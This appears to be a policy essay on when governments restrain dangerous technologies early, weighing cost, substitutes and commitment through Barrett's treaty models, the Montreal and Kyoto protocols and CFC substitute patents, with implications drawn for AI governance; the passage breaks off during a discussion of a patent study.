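# When holding back is cheap: cost and substitutes as conditions for early restraint on dangerous technology, and what they imply for AI

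## What restraint costs, and what counts as a substitute

Technological restraint is a decision by a government, company or group of states to delay, limit or forgo a technology that it could pursue and expects to gain from. Historical examples follow no obvious pattern. Governments began to phase out CFCs, a family of ozone-destroying chemicals, before scientists had fully proved the damage, and they renounced biological weapons while keeping other terrible weapons. But *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started to clean them up. One possible explanation for the difference is that governments gave up early what they could easily do without. If so, the successes are poor evidence about technologies that are hard to give up, and many people expect artificial intelligence to be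 one of those.

The words "could pursue and expects to gain from" exclude technologies that nobody wanted or nobody could build, but these are hard to identify afterwards. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected cases of restraint for Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), including radiological weapons, weather control and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. He warns that when a state turns down a promising technology because of its risk or cost, later observers tend to conclude that it would never have worked. In his cases, some states thought the technology too costly or redundant, others stopped because of infighting or diplomatic haggling, and a few seem to have worried about the danger.

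Other definitions are narrower. Maas reserves the word "restraint" for withholding a technology indefinitely, which excludes delay. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from the research group AI Impacts, collects case studies of actors who might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. An army that gives up a gas weapon because the wind may blow the gas back over its own trenches shows restraint in the broad sense, but it falls outside the AI Impacts definition because the army itself would be harmed.

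Early action means binding limits that governments adopt before the harm is fully proven or has fully occurred. A substitute is another product, weapon or method that does enough of the same job at a bearable price. It can be worse than the thing it replaces, and it can be very different. If a weapon's job is to deter, for example, another kind of weapon may do. Substitutes can also cause harm. Some American pesticide rules pushed farmers towards compounds that broke down faster in the environment but were more acutely toxic. When no substitute is ready for some use, a ban often includes an exemption that keeps that use legal.

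### The kinds of cost

The cost of restraint is everything an actor gives up by holding back. Part of it is the direct cost of complying, such as the money and time a motorist spends on an exhaust test. Another part is forgone benefit. Parents who decide against a garden pond because they have a toddler spend nothing, but they go without the pond. The rest is advantage lost to rivals. A shop that closes on Sundays loses customers to a competitor across the road that stays open, but if both close, most of the trade moves to Saturday. The relative cost is the part that arises only because rivals do not hold back too. A joint agreement can remove it, provided each side can tell that the other is complying. Relative cost also comes up in arguments about AI. Barnett (2026), for example, writes in *The Closing Window* that a state which slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind.

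Economists count forgone benefits as costs, along with direct spending, because the cost of anything is the most valuable opportunity given up to get it. Official figures cover much less. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes what American agencies usually count when they estimate the cost of an environmental rule. They always include capital and running expenses, rarely include the government's own monitoring and enforcement, and leave out distracted managers, disrupted production, discouraged investment and slower innovation. In economy-wide models that try to capture the indirect effects of higher prices, the long-run social cost is 30 to 50 per cent above direct compliance spending, although Harrington and his co-authors doubt that anyone can test such models against real outcomes. These omissions may not matter much for a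 chimney filter, but most of the cost of banning a whole technology is likely to be forgone benefit, which official estimates cover least well, so it is worth checking which costs are included in any claim that an act of restraint "cost little".

It also matters who bears the cost. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that regulation often lags because the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. A limit that costs a nation almost nothing may therefore ruin one industry, and that industry, or the ministry that looks after it, may be able to block the limit. One way to overcome such a veto is a side payment, meaning money or other help that makes it worthwhile for a party to join an agreement. Sometimes no payment is necessary because the firm stands to gain from the limit. Du Pont, for example,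 held patents on several promising substitutes for CFCs and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to win market share.

Society can also lose a lot from restraint when everyone with a say in the decision loses little. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses trials in which researchers would have deliberately infected volunteers with covid to test vaccines. Such trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna could have profited from the earlier date. Regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but hardly any if they fail to approve something good. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The doubt is fair, and it applies to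 any explanation of restraint based on how much is given up. Decisions depend on how much the people who can stop a technology would lose by holding back, and national totals may be a bad guide to that.

### Expected and realised cost

What people expect restraint to cost when they decide on it (the expected cost) can be very different from what it turns out to cost (the realised cost). Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, industry estimates were as high as $1,500 per ton of emissions avoided. By the end of the decade, permits to emit a ton sold for about $150.

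That famous case is not typical. Harrington and his co-authors compared regulatory agencies' forecasts for 25 environmental and workplace rules with later assessments. Total cost came in below the forecast for 12 rules and above it for 6. One reason for the overestimates was unforeseen innovation. Another was that some rules cut pollution by less than the agency had predicted, which also made them less expensive. The two main federal agencies' forecasts of cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high. Per-unit forecasts were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits.

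Industry's cost forecasts look worse. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) reports a study by Hart Hodges of twelve rules in which every forecast was too high, eleven of them by more than a factor of two. This is roughly what one would expect from firms trying to avoid the rules. Builders of public works have the opposite motive, to make costs look low, and their projects are notorious for going over budget.

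Simpson, an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), shows that the usual evidence does not establish that restraint generally costs less than people fear. Suppose nine rules out of ten cost 80 and the tenth costs 280. The average is 100, so a forecast of 100 is right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Averaging the ratio of forecast to outcome is also misleading. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, a forecast of 100 is again right on average, but the ratio is 2 in one case and about 0.67 in the other. The mean of the two ratios is 1.33, which wrongly suggests that the forecast was exaggerated.

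Simpson proposed a different test, regressing forecasts on outcomes. If the forecasts were unbiased, the line should pass through the origin with a slope of one, and he could not reject that hypothesis. But he had only 18 usable pairs, so this is weak evidence either way. His remark that the forecasts may be inaccurate more than biased seems the safer conclusion. The evidence has stayed thin since then. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) drew on studies of 13 significant EPA rules.

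The distinction between expected and actual cost matters for explaining restraint because governments act on what they expect. A sacrifice that proved small ten years later may not have looked small at the time, and the decision itself may have lowered the cost by prompting firms to look for alternatives. Economists call this induced innovation, meaning research and invention prompted by a rule or the expectation of one.

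### Why timing matters

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the dilemma of control. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) quotes his short version: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Cars are very hard to change now that everyone knows the harms.

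Restraint becomes harder over time for two reasons. The first, which Collingridge stressed, is entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. The second is political, because a widely used technology has owners, workers and customers with an interest in keeping it. Early on, the benefits are mostly promises and few people rely on them.

Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he wanted societies to keep several technical options alive, for instance by relying on many small units of production instead of a few huge ones. He admitted that this flexibility is expensive. Croy objects that the expense undermines the advice, because if nobody in 1908 could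 foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could work out how much to pay to stay flexible about it. Croy's own answer is that some effects are easier to predict than others. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010) complain in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. The historical record also makes the dilemma look less severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a novel technology often does harm by a familiar route, such as smoke or toxic waste, and regulators can then act before they understand the technology itself. The same article finds control hardest when the technology is a diffuse, expansive and weakly defined set of capabilities, a description that fits AI well. *An Instrument to Evaluate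 Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that generative AI spread faster than policy could develop, and that many risks came to light only after wide deployment.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, applies the dilemma to AI. A frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. A limit on training would therefore affect only a few very large data centres. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, states would have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy. Barnett concludes that governments should accept what he considers relatively small burdens now to keep the option of stopping later.

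*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes the same argument in economic terms. Technology is hard to reverse, so holding back now has option value, meaning that it preserves the chance to stop later if people learn that the danger is too great. But the paper also concludes, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, partly because continued scaling has taught people so much about the benefits and dangers. This is Collingridge's difficulty again, because some of the knowledge that would justify restraint comes only from going ahead. Anyone who holds back early therefore has to give up benefits before knowing how much harm that will prevent.

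### Three explanations

There are three competing explanations for early restraint. The first is that governments hold back when they already expect to give up little, usually because a substitute exists or the technology has disappointed them. The second is that committing to a credible limit makes the sacrifice small, because it leads firms and researchers to look for substitutes they would not otherwise have sought. The third is that other forces, such as moral norms, public fear or regulators' incentives, can sustain restraint even when the sacrifice is large and remains so.

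Dates help to tell the two accounts apart. A good substitute that was on sale before anyone proposed a limit supports the cheapness account, and one that appeared years after a binding decision supports commitment. If no good substitute ever appeared and the limit still held, something other than price kept it in place. Dates are not always decisive, because firms that expect a rule may start researching substitutes well before governments sign anything.

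The successes of restraint that people remember are also a biased sample. Maas points out in an essay for Verfassungsblog that people remember new weapons and failed treaties much better than technologies that nobody built. Variation within a single case, where the same governments stood to lose a lot from restraint for some uses or in some years and little in others, is therefore better evidence than a long list of cases.

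## The view that states hold back when holding back is cheap

No authority above governments can force a country to sign a treaty or to stay in one. A treaty that limits a technology therefore has to leave each member better off, in its own estimate, than it would be outside. People who think that states hold back only when they lose little by it start from this fact. If countries join only the agreements that suit them, the most widely joined agreements will tend to demand little. The economist Scott Barrett put the argument into mathematical form in the 1990s.

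### Barrett's model

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) looked for treaties that could hold together without outside enforcement. Such a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) presents a simpler version of the theory that needs only arithmetic.

Suppose 100 identical countries each decide whether to cut their use of a harmful product. A cut costs the country that makes it 5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 2. Each country is therefore 3 worse off if it cuts, whatever the others do, so none of them does. Yet if all 100 made the cut, each would gain 200 at a cost of 5, leaving it 195 better off.

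Now suppose that some of them consider a treaty whose members decide together what is best for the group. Two members would each receive 4 and pay 5, so they would not cut. Three members would each receive 6 and pay 5, a gain of 1. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop cutting and the leaver would get 0 instead of 1. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it already receives 6 without paying anything, and as a member it would receive 8 and pay 5, keeping only 3. In this version of the model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit. Here 5 divided by 2 is 2.5, so the treaty has three members.

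Barrett also tested whether countries do better when they deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheats. With these numbers, repeated dealing can sustain full cooperation among three countries at most. If all 100 countries were cutting and one cheated for a year, the other 99 would have to punish it by stopping their own cuts while the cheat made amends. Each of them would receive only 2 during that time, compared with 195 if they forgave the cheat. They would forgive it, so the threat deters nobody. Barrett also tried assuming that countries always keep their treaty promises, but this makes no difference in the example because the hard part is getting countries to join.

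The cost of a cut has an odd effect in this model, as the table shows for the same 100 countries and benefit of 2.

| Cost of a cut | Countries that cut | Total gain | Total gain if all cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 100, by treaty | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 3, by treaty | 585 | 19,500 |
| 3 | 2, by treaty | 394 | 19,700 |
| 1 | 100, without a treaty | 19,900 | 19,900 |

When the cost falls from 5 to 3, the treaty shrinks and the world is worse off, because two countries are now enough to make cutting worthwhile for the group. At a cost of 199 everyone signs, but each country gains only 1. Barrett concludes that countries can sustain full cooperation worldwide only when there is little to gain from it. A cost below 2 transforms the outcome, because each country then gains from cutting even if no other country does. "Cheap" in this theory therefore means that the cost is lower than the benefit a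 country gets from its own restraint. A fall in cost that stops short of this may not help at all.

A chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization works through a model of Barrett's in which ten countries choose how much to cut pollution, and each further cut costs more than the last. Only three countries sign a treaty, which raises the world's total net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reports that under another common set of assumptions a stable treaty has at most four members, however many countries there are. Making the countries different from one another is of limited help, since in one such study large treaties were stable only if they included countries that contribute little to the common good. The countries in these models are simplified, and the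 exact numbers depend on the assumptions.

### Three ways to change the result

A good enough substitute is the simplest remedy. If it lowers the cost of a cut from 5 to 1, every country gains by switching, and nobody needs to persuade or threaten anyone. Barrett thinks ozone was close to this case for rich countries, because the benefit of banning ozone-destroying chemicals was so large relative to the cost that each of them would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one.

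Countries could also offer side payments to others that cut. A country that cuts loses 3 on balance, so a payment of 3 would cover its loss. Any two other countries together gain 4 from the extra cut, so they could afford to pay. But each would prefer that somebody else pay, so the payments are also subject to free-riding. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, finds that when treaties must enforce themselves, payments alone have "virtually no effect" on what countries can sustain. Payments can still extend an agreement to poor countries if rich ones have solved the problem among themselves.

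The last remedy is a penalty on outsiders, usually a restriction on trade. A penalty of 3 removes the advantage of staying out, and a larger one makes joining the better choice. If every country expects the penalty, all 100 sign and none is penalized. But the size of the penalty depends on how many countries impose it. If an outsider loses 0.1 for each member that refuses to trade with it, three members can inflict a loss of only 0.3, while thirty can inflict 3. The treaty therefore stays small unless it passes about thirty members, after which every country wants to join.

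Economists call this a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared goal such as a stable climate produces, at best, a coordination game, so countries may reach the good outcome or get stuck in the bad one. Trade restrictions usually also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may not believe the threat to use them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may be neither credible nor legitimate.

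### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. Almost every country has joined. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, and the United States never ratified it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), argues that the outcome of both treaties depended largely on the American position, which in turn depended largely on domestic costs and benefits.

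Sunstein's figures for the United States, in billions of dollars, are below. The Montreal estimates come from the EPA and are in 1985 dollars. He compiled the Kyoto estimates, which are in 1990 dollars, from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Policy | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's limits, US acting alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
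| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's limits, US acting alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The benefits of the Montreal Protocol are mostly to health. Without controls, the EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than five million extra deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Any forecast that far ahead is questionable, and the EPA used a low discount rate, which gives more weight to harm in the far future. But even if it had overstated the benefits of the United States acting alone by a factor of 60, they would still have exceeded the costs. The United States still wanted a treaty because its share of the problem was shrinking. By 2100, the ozone layer was forecast to lose 50 per cent without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the Protocol.

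Estimates of Kyoto's cost varied much more. An early analysis in the Clinton administration put the cost at $70 to $110 a year on the average family's energy bill, while an industry-funded study put it at $2,700 per household. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates ranged from $91 billion, if countries could trade emission permits worldwide, to $852 billion, if they could not trade them effectively. Even $91 billion is several times their estimate of the benefit to the United States, which was small because the treaty would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. On these numbers, the United States would have lost from Kyoto even if every other party had complied. A penalty for staying out might have made staying out worse, but the United States would still have lost from the treaty.

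Sunstein uses this contrast to explain why one treaty succeeded and the other struggled. It is probably the best evidence for the cheapness view, but the treaties differed more in expected benefit than in cost. Kyoto's expected cost was about 15 times Montreal's, while Montreal's expected benefit was about 300 times Kyoto's. Even if the costs had been swapped, Montreal would still have been an excellent bargain at $325 billion, and Kyoto would still have been a bad one at $21 billion for a country that expected $12 billion from it. The low price of giving up CFCs may have mattered a great deal in politics by weakening industry's opposition, but in the official accounts the danger of ozone loss mattered more.

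Better evidence that cost mattered comes from within the ozone case. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans, exempting uses that the EPA considered essential. Consumers had already cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and Sunstein remarks that spray cans are not central to daily life. CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners did the same damage, but the ban did not cover those appliances, which people would have missed much more. When the United States began to support international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing extra.

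The early ban also had less support than its low cost might suggest. In 1982, American delegates to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known then what they had since learned. By 1982 a new administration that distrusted regulation had taken office, and the scientific case looked weaker than it would a few years later, but costs had not risen.

### How Montreal changed the payoffs

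Poor countries had less reason than rich ones to give up CFCs. They used few but expected to need more. Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so many of these countries also had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer. China and India pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for over 90 per cent of CFCs.

Negotiators responded by making it more costly to stay out of the treaty and cheaper to join. They restricted trade in the controlled chemicals between members and non-members, which also protected members' cuts by preventing producers from moving to a country outside the treaty and selling back to members. A grace period let developing countries increase their use up to a set level for ten years, then gave them another ten years to halve it. In 1990 the parties added a fund, which Sunstein puts at $400 million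 initially, to help with the remaining expense.

Together, these provisions can succeed where each would fail alone. In the example with 100 countries, a cut leaves a country 3 worse off. If a grace period saves it 1 and a fund pays it 1, a trade penalty of 1 makes up the difference. Barrett explains the fund by saying that rich countries were already willing to cut their own emissions, so the hard part became getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

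Kyoto had some of the same features. It exempted developing countries from limits, and donors later pledged $410 million a year to help them acquire cleaner technology. But it had no trade penalty for countries that stayed out, and the money was tiny compared with the cost of using less fossil fuel. Barrett thinks the negotiators focused on targets and timetables and neglected the harder task of getting countries to take part. *Earth stewardship*, a 2022 paper, describes a later proposal by Nordhaus to copy the approach that worked for ozone. Countries with climate policies would give each other trade benefits and deny them to other countries.

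### Why countries took different sides

Barrett assumes identical countries, but real ones differ in how much a problem harms them and how much it costs them to fix it. The political scientists Detlev Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta built a theory on those differences in *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994). A "pusher" is vulnerable to the harm and can cut its pollution cheaply, so the theory predicts that it will push for strict limits. A "dragger" has little to fear and faces high costs, so it is expected to resist them. "Intermediates" are vulnerable but face high costs, while "bystanders" have low vulnerability and low costs. They applied the scheme to the negotiations over ozone and over European sulphur emissions, and found that it predicted countries' positions fairly well.

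The view also fits the early climate negotiations. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) lists estimates of the damage that 2.5°C of warming would do to each major emitter. The richer European countries would lose 2.83 per cent of national income, the United States 0.45 per cent and China 0.22 per cent, while Russia would gain slightly. Europe did seek tighter limits than the United States or China wanted. India faced the largest loss, at 4.93 per cent, but it was also the poorest of these emitters and refused binding limits, roughly as one would expect of an intermediate.

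Some governments also promised less at Kyoto than they seemed to. Russia agreed to keep its emissions at or below the 1990 level when the collapse of its economy had already reduced them to 70 per cent of that level. Germany accepted a cut of 8 per cent when its emissions had already fallen by 10 per cent because of reunification and the closure of East German industry. Britain also accepted a cut of 8 per cent, and its emissions had already fallen by 5 per cent. Sunstein's explanation is that countries accepted targets they had helped to write and did not find very demanding.

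Britain fits the scheme less well. It resisted limits on CFCs for years and then became one of the leading advocates of limits on greenhouse gases. National costs can explain the change, since CFC exports earned Britain a lot of foreign exchange and its climate target was easy to meet. But much of the cost of CFC limits fell on a single company, Imperial Chemical Industries, which had great influence over the British position. Around 1990 the company realised it could make money from replacement chemicals, and European governments moved from resisting stricter controls to asking for them. An analyst who looked only at Britain as a whole would have missed the main reason for its behaviour. However, if researchers can choose after the event whose costs to count, the explanation risks becoming circular, because they can make almost any position look self-interested.

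### Replies to Sunstein

Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who worked in the US government from 1992 to 2001, disputes in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008) that cost-benefit analysis explains American policy on Kyoto. From what he saw, no commonly accepted analysis played a strong role. Agencies with different mandates bargained with one another, and they did not all treat costs and benefits the same way. He also considers the estimates too speculative to mean anything, because nobody could put a reliable price on a shift in ocean currents or on the chance that Kyoto would lead to stronger treaties later.

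Magraw gives political reasons instead. Congress was hostile to regulation, and powerful members supported coal. The Bush administration disliked binding international law and had close ties to the oil industry. Ratification needed two-thirds of the senators present, at a time of bitter partisanship. When one of Magraw's staff asked President Bush in 2001 why he would not sign Kyoto, Bush answered that it "wouldn't be cool", according to people who were there, though their accounts differ on the exact words.

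Some of this list is compatible with the cheapness view. Ties to oil and coal, for example, matter because those industries would have borne much of the cost. Bush's attitudes also cannot explain why the Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997, under President Clinton, against any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries. Magraw is right that this was not a vote on Kyoto itself, which neither president ever sent to the Senate, but the vote shows that senators in both parties were concerned about cost.

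Other items on the list have little to do with cost, and one is a problem for the theory. The Senate had also failed to approve the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, even though industry, environmental groups, the security establishment and both presidents supported it. Cost doesn't explain why a country stays out of a treaty when nearly everyone who would bear that cost wants to join.

Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan, both then at the Congressional Budget Office, accept that perceived costs and benefits matter, but they object to how Sunstein measured the benefits and how he proposed to improve the bargain. He had suggested bringing China into a climate agreement by giving it extra emission permits that it could sell. Orszag and Dinan reply that this would only transfer income from the United States to China. It would improve the bargain for China but worsen it for the United States, whose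 reluctance was the problem Sunstein wanted to solve. Side payments made in permits therefore have the same difficulty as other side payments.

They also argue that the damage estimates leave out most of what people fear about climate change. The underlying study allowed for a catastrophe that would cost a quarter of the world's income, but it converted that small and very uncertain chance into a modest, certain loss. A government might reasonably treat emission cuts as insurance and pay much more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. If so, the same cuts could look worthwhile to one government and not to another, even if they agreed on the cost. Sunstein's argument allows for this, since it relies on perceptions, but that makes it harder to predict which sacrifices a government will think small.

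### Cheaper clean energy and the Paris Agreement

Sunstein predicted that the United States would ratify a treaty to cut greenhouse gases only if the perceived costs fell or the perceived benefits rose. Since he wrote, solar power, wind power and batteries have become far cheaper, and in many places a new solar or wind farm now produces electricity for less than a new coal plant. Yet the United States has not become a steadier member of climate agreements, which suggests that cheap substitutes are not enough to secure restraint.

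International climate commitments have not become stricter as clean energy has become cheaper. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires less of its members than the Kyoto Protocol did, since each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and withdrew again with effect from January 2026, and each reversal followed a change of president. Clean energy was getting cheaper for most of that period, so its price cannot explain the three reversals.

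One reasonable defense of the cheapness view is that the price of solar power is only part of the cost of restraint. The United States has become the world's largest producer of oil and gas, and the firms, workers and U.S. states that depend on them would have more to lose from strict limits than they did in 1997. The benefit the country would forgo may therefore have grown even as the substitute became cheaper.

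The other answer is that treaty membership is a poor measure of what a country does. Where clean power is the cheapest option, companies build it whether or not their government belongs to the Paris Agreement, just as all 100 countries in the example cut without a treaty once the cost falls to 1. This is a good point, but it makes the view less informative about restraint, since a company that builds a solar farm because it is cheaper than a coal plant gives up nothing it expected to gain from. The view is most useful for decisions where holding back still costs something. In those cases, as the American record on Paris suggests, a lower cost makes restraint easier to choose but doesn't ensure that anyone will choose it.

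The view also leaves open where low costs come from. Barrett treats the payoffs as given when negotiations begin, and the EPA's $21 billion was a forecast made before the limits took effect. The Montreal Protocol ended up costing even less, because substitutes arrived sooner and were cheaper than expected. Sunstein accepts that unilateral American action on climate might have prompted similar innovation, but he calls that strategy a gamble.

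## The view that commitment creates the substitutes: evidence from CFCs

If governments hold back only when they already have a cheap alternative, an early limit on a technology has to wait until somebody finds one. But waiting is a mistake if a binding limit is what makes firms look for alternatives. CFCs are a good test because they were much easier to replace in some of their many uses than in others, and because patents show roughly when firms worked on the substitutes.

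### What CFCs did

A CFC molecule contains only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Researchers working for General Motors identified CFCs as refrigerants in 1928, when the fluids used in refrigerators were either poisonous or flammable. CFCs were cheap and barely toxic, and they did not burn or corrode metal. Over the next four decades, DuPont and other producers promoted them for many other uses.

In a spray can, the CFC only had to push the contents out. Hydrocarbon gases and hand pumps can also do that, and a roll-on deodorant needs no propellant. None of these alternatives required much research, and some cost less than the CFC version.

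Foam makers used CFCs to blow the bubbles in plastic. For fast-food boxes they could switch to HCFC-22, a related chemical that does much less damage to ozone than CFC-12. Firms already produced HCFC-22 on a large scale, and American food regulators approved it for this purpose in 1988. Electronics companies, which cleaned microchips and circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113, had a harder task because they had to change how they worked. For example, they could wash parts with water-based cleaners or solder in a way that left nothing to clean.

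Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder still. A refrigerant takes up heat as it evaporates inside the appliance and gives it off as it condenses outside. A replacement has to do this at suitable temperatures and pressures without damaging the seals or the lubricant, and preferably in machines that people already own. Chemists knew that the best candidates resembled CFCs but had hydrogen in place of some of the chlorine (HCFCs) or all of it (HFCs), and patents on such molecules went back to the 1930s. But firms had little or no commercial experience with most of them, and still had to find out how toxic they were, how to make them cheaply in bulk and how to adapt equipment to them.

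### From the first warning to the phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. They called for a boycott and a ban on CFC spray cans, which at the time caused about half of the world's ozone-depleting emissions. Industry fought back, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. But the household products company SC Johnson switched to hydrocarbon propellants and advertised the change, and competitors followed.

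Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that almost every American company had given up non-essential CFC sprays before federal agencies banned them in 1978. They took part in many of the later events they describe, and they write warmly of the officials and companies involved. Sunstein credits the ban with a fall of nearly 95 per cent in American aerosol production, which must mean CFC sprays, since other sprays took their place. If most companies had switched before the ban, shoppers and competitors deserve much of the credit for that fall.

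Canada, Sweden and a few other countries adopted similar bans, but the European Community refused and relied on voluntary codes. Its industry warned that regulation would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. European manufacturers denied that alternatives were available, although the sprays they sold in the United States contained no CFCs. As late as 1987, cosmetic and convenience sprays accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer.

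For almost a decade, a cheap and proven substitute was on sale and European governments did not require anyone to use it. This counts against the view that cheap substitutes explain restraint. The view can still hold if the cost that mattered was the loss to CFC producers such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). They would have lost sales however little a pump spray cost, so who sold the substitute would have mattered more than its price.

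DuPont and other American producers began looking for substitutes for the uses where CFCs were harder to replace in the late 1970s, when more regulation seemed likely. The EPA proposed in 1980 to freeze all remaining uses, but industry blocked the plan, and the incoming Reagan administration was hostile to regulation. Around 1981 the manufacturers stopped their research. They had estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and nobody would pay that while CFCs remained legal.

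DuPont changed its position in 1986, after British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. It still denied that CFCs posed an imminent hazard, but it now supported an international freeze on emissions. Sunstein considers its reasons unclear and suggests both public relations and the chance to sell new products. DuPont also had little to lose, since CFCs brought in only 2.2 per cent of its revenue, even though it made about half of those sold in the United States. It worried more about relative cost, and warned that production might move to countries outside an agreement unless membership was wide.

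At the 1987 talks the United States proposed a 95 per cent cut, while the European Community would accept only a freeze. They settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998. ICI, whose interests had shaped the British position, remained sceptical of the science even after the signing. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

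### Were the substitutes ready?

Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans were plainly available before governments committed to controls, so the dispute is about uses where CFCs were harder to replace. According to Sunstein, industry's change of position in 1986 apparently followed significant progress towards safe substitutes, and American producers expected an advantage over foreign rivals in selling them. Rabe (2026) reports that some major American firms were already developing expertise and securing patents in the next generation of chemicals, which divided the industry and helped the treaty pass. European officials speculated at the time that American producers had secretly developed substitutes, and that this explained why the Reagan administration favoured strict controls.

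The forecast price of substitutes hardly changed between 1981 and 1987, which suggests that there had been no breakthrough. In 1987 an international team of experts assembled by the EPA estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which was no better than the manufacturers' estimate when they abandoned their research. The prospect of regulation, by contrast, had changed a great deal. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) included a section on how delays in the availability of substitutes would affect costs, so officials apparently could not count on having them in time.

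A substitute at five times the price could still have been affordable. CFCs sold for at most $1.75 a kilogram, so the extra cost would have been at most $7 a kilogram, and a household refrigerator holds much less than a kilogram. Most of the expense was in testing the chemicals, building plants and redesigning equipment. Firms had reason to spend that money only if they expected that customers would have to switch.

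Car air conditioning shows how much this expectation mattered. Soon after the treaty, car manufacturers jointly announced that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as it was available. Nobody yet produced it commercially, and regulators had not finished approving it. Andersen and colleagues write that the announcement gave chemical companies the confidence to invest long before the treaty would have required it. The commitment therefore came before the commercial product, although chemists had known about the molecule for decades.

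### What the patents show

The economist Eugenie Dugoua made the first quantitative study of whether the Montreal Protocol caused more research on CFC substitutes or whether the work had already been done (*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, 2023; final version in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, 2025). She listed 14 molecules that experts regarded as the best candidates to replace CFCs, taking 12 from a December 1988 report and two from histories of the negotiations. She then searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every name chemists use for them. At least one of the molecules appeared in 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

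Few of these documents date from before 1987, and their number grew little until then. But many kinds of research expanded in the 1990s, so Dugoua needed to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. She compared the CFC substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, a group of 171 industrial substances that includes benzene and formaldehyde. These have similar uses to the substitutes but are unrelated to the ozone layer. From this group she selected the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the trend most similar to the substitutes' before 1987. She also used software that sorts documents by vocabulary to adjust for differences in the industries and applications they covered.

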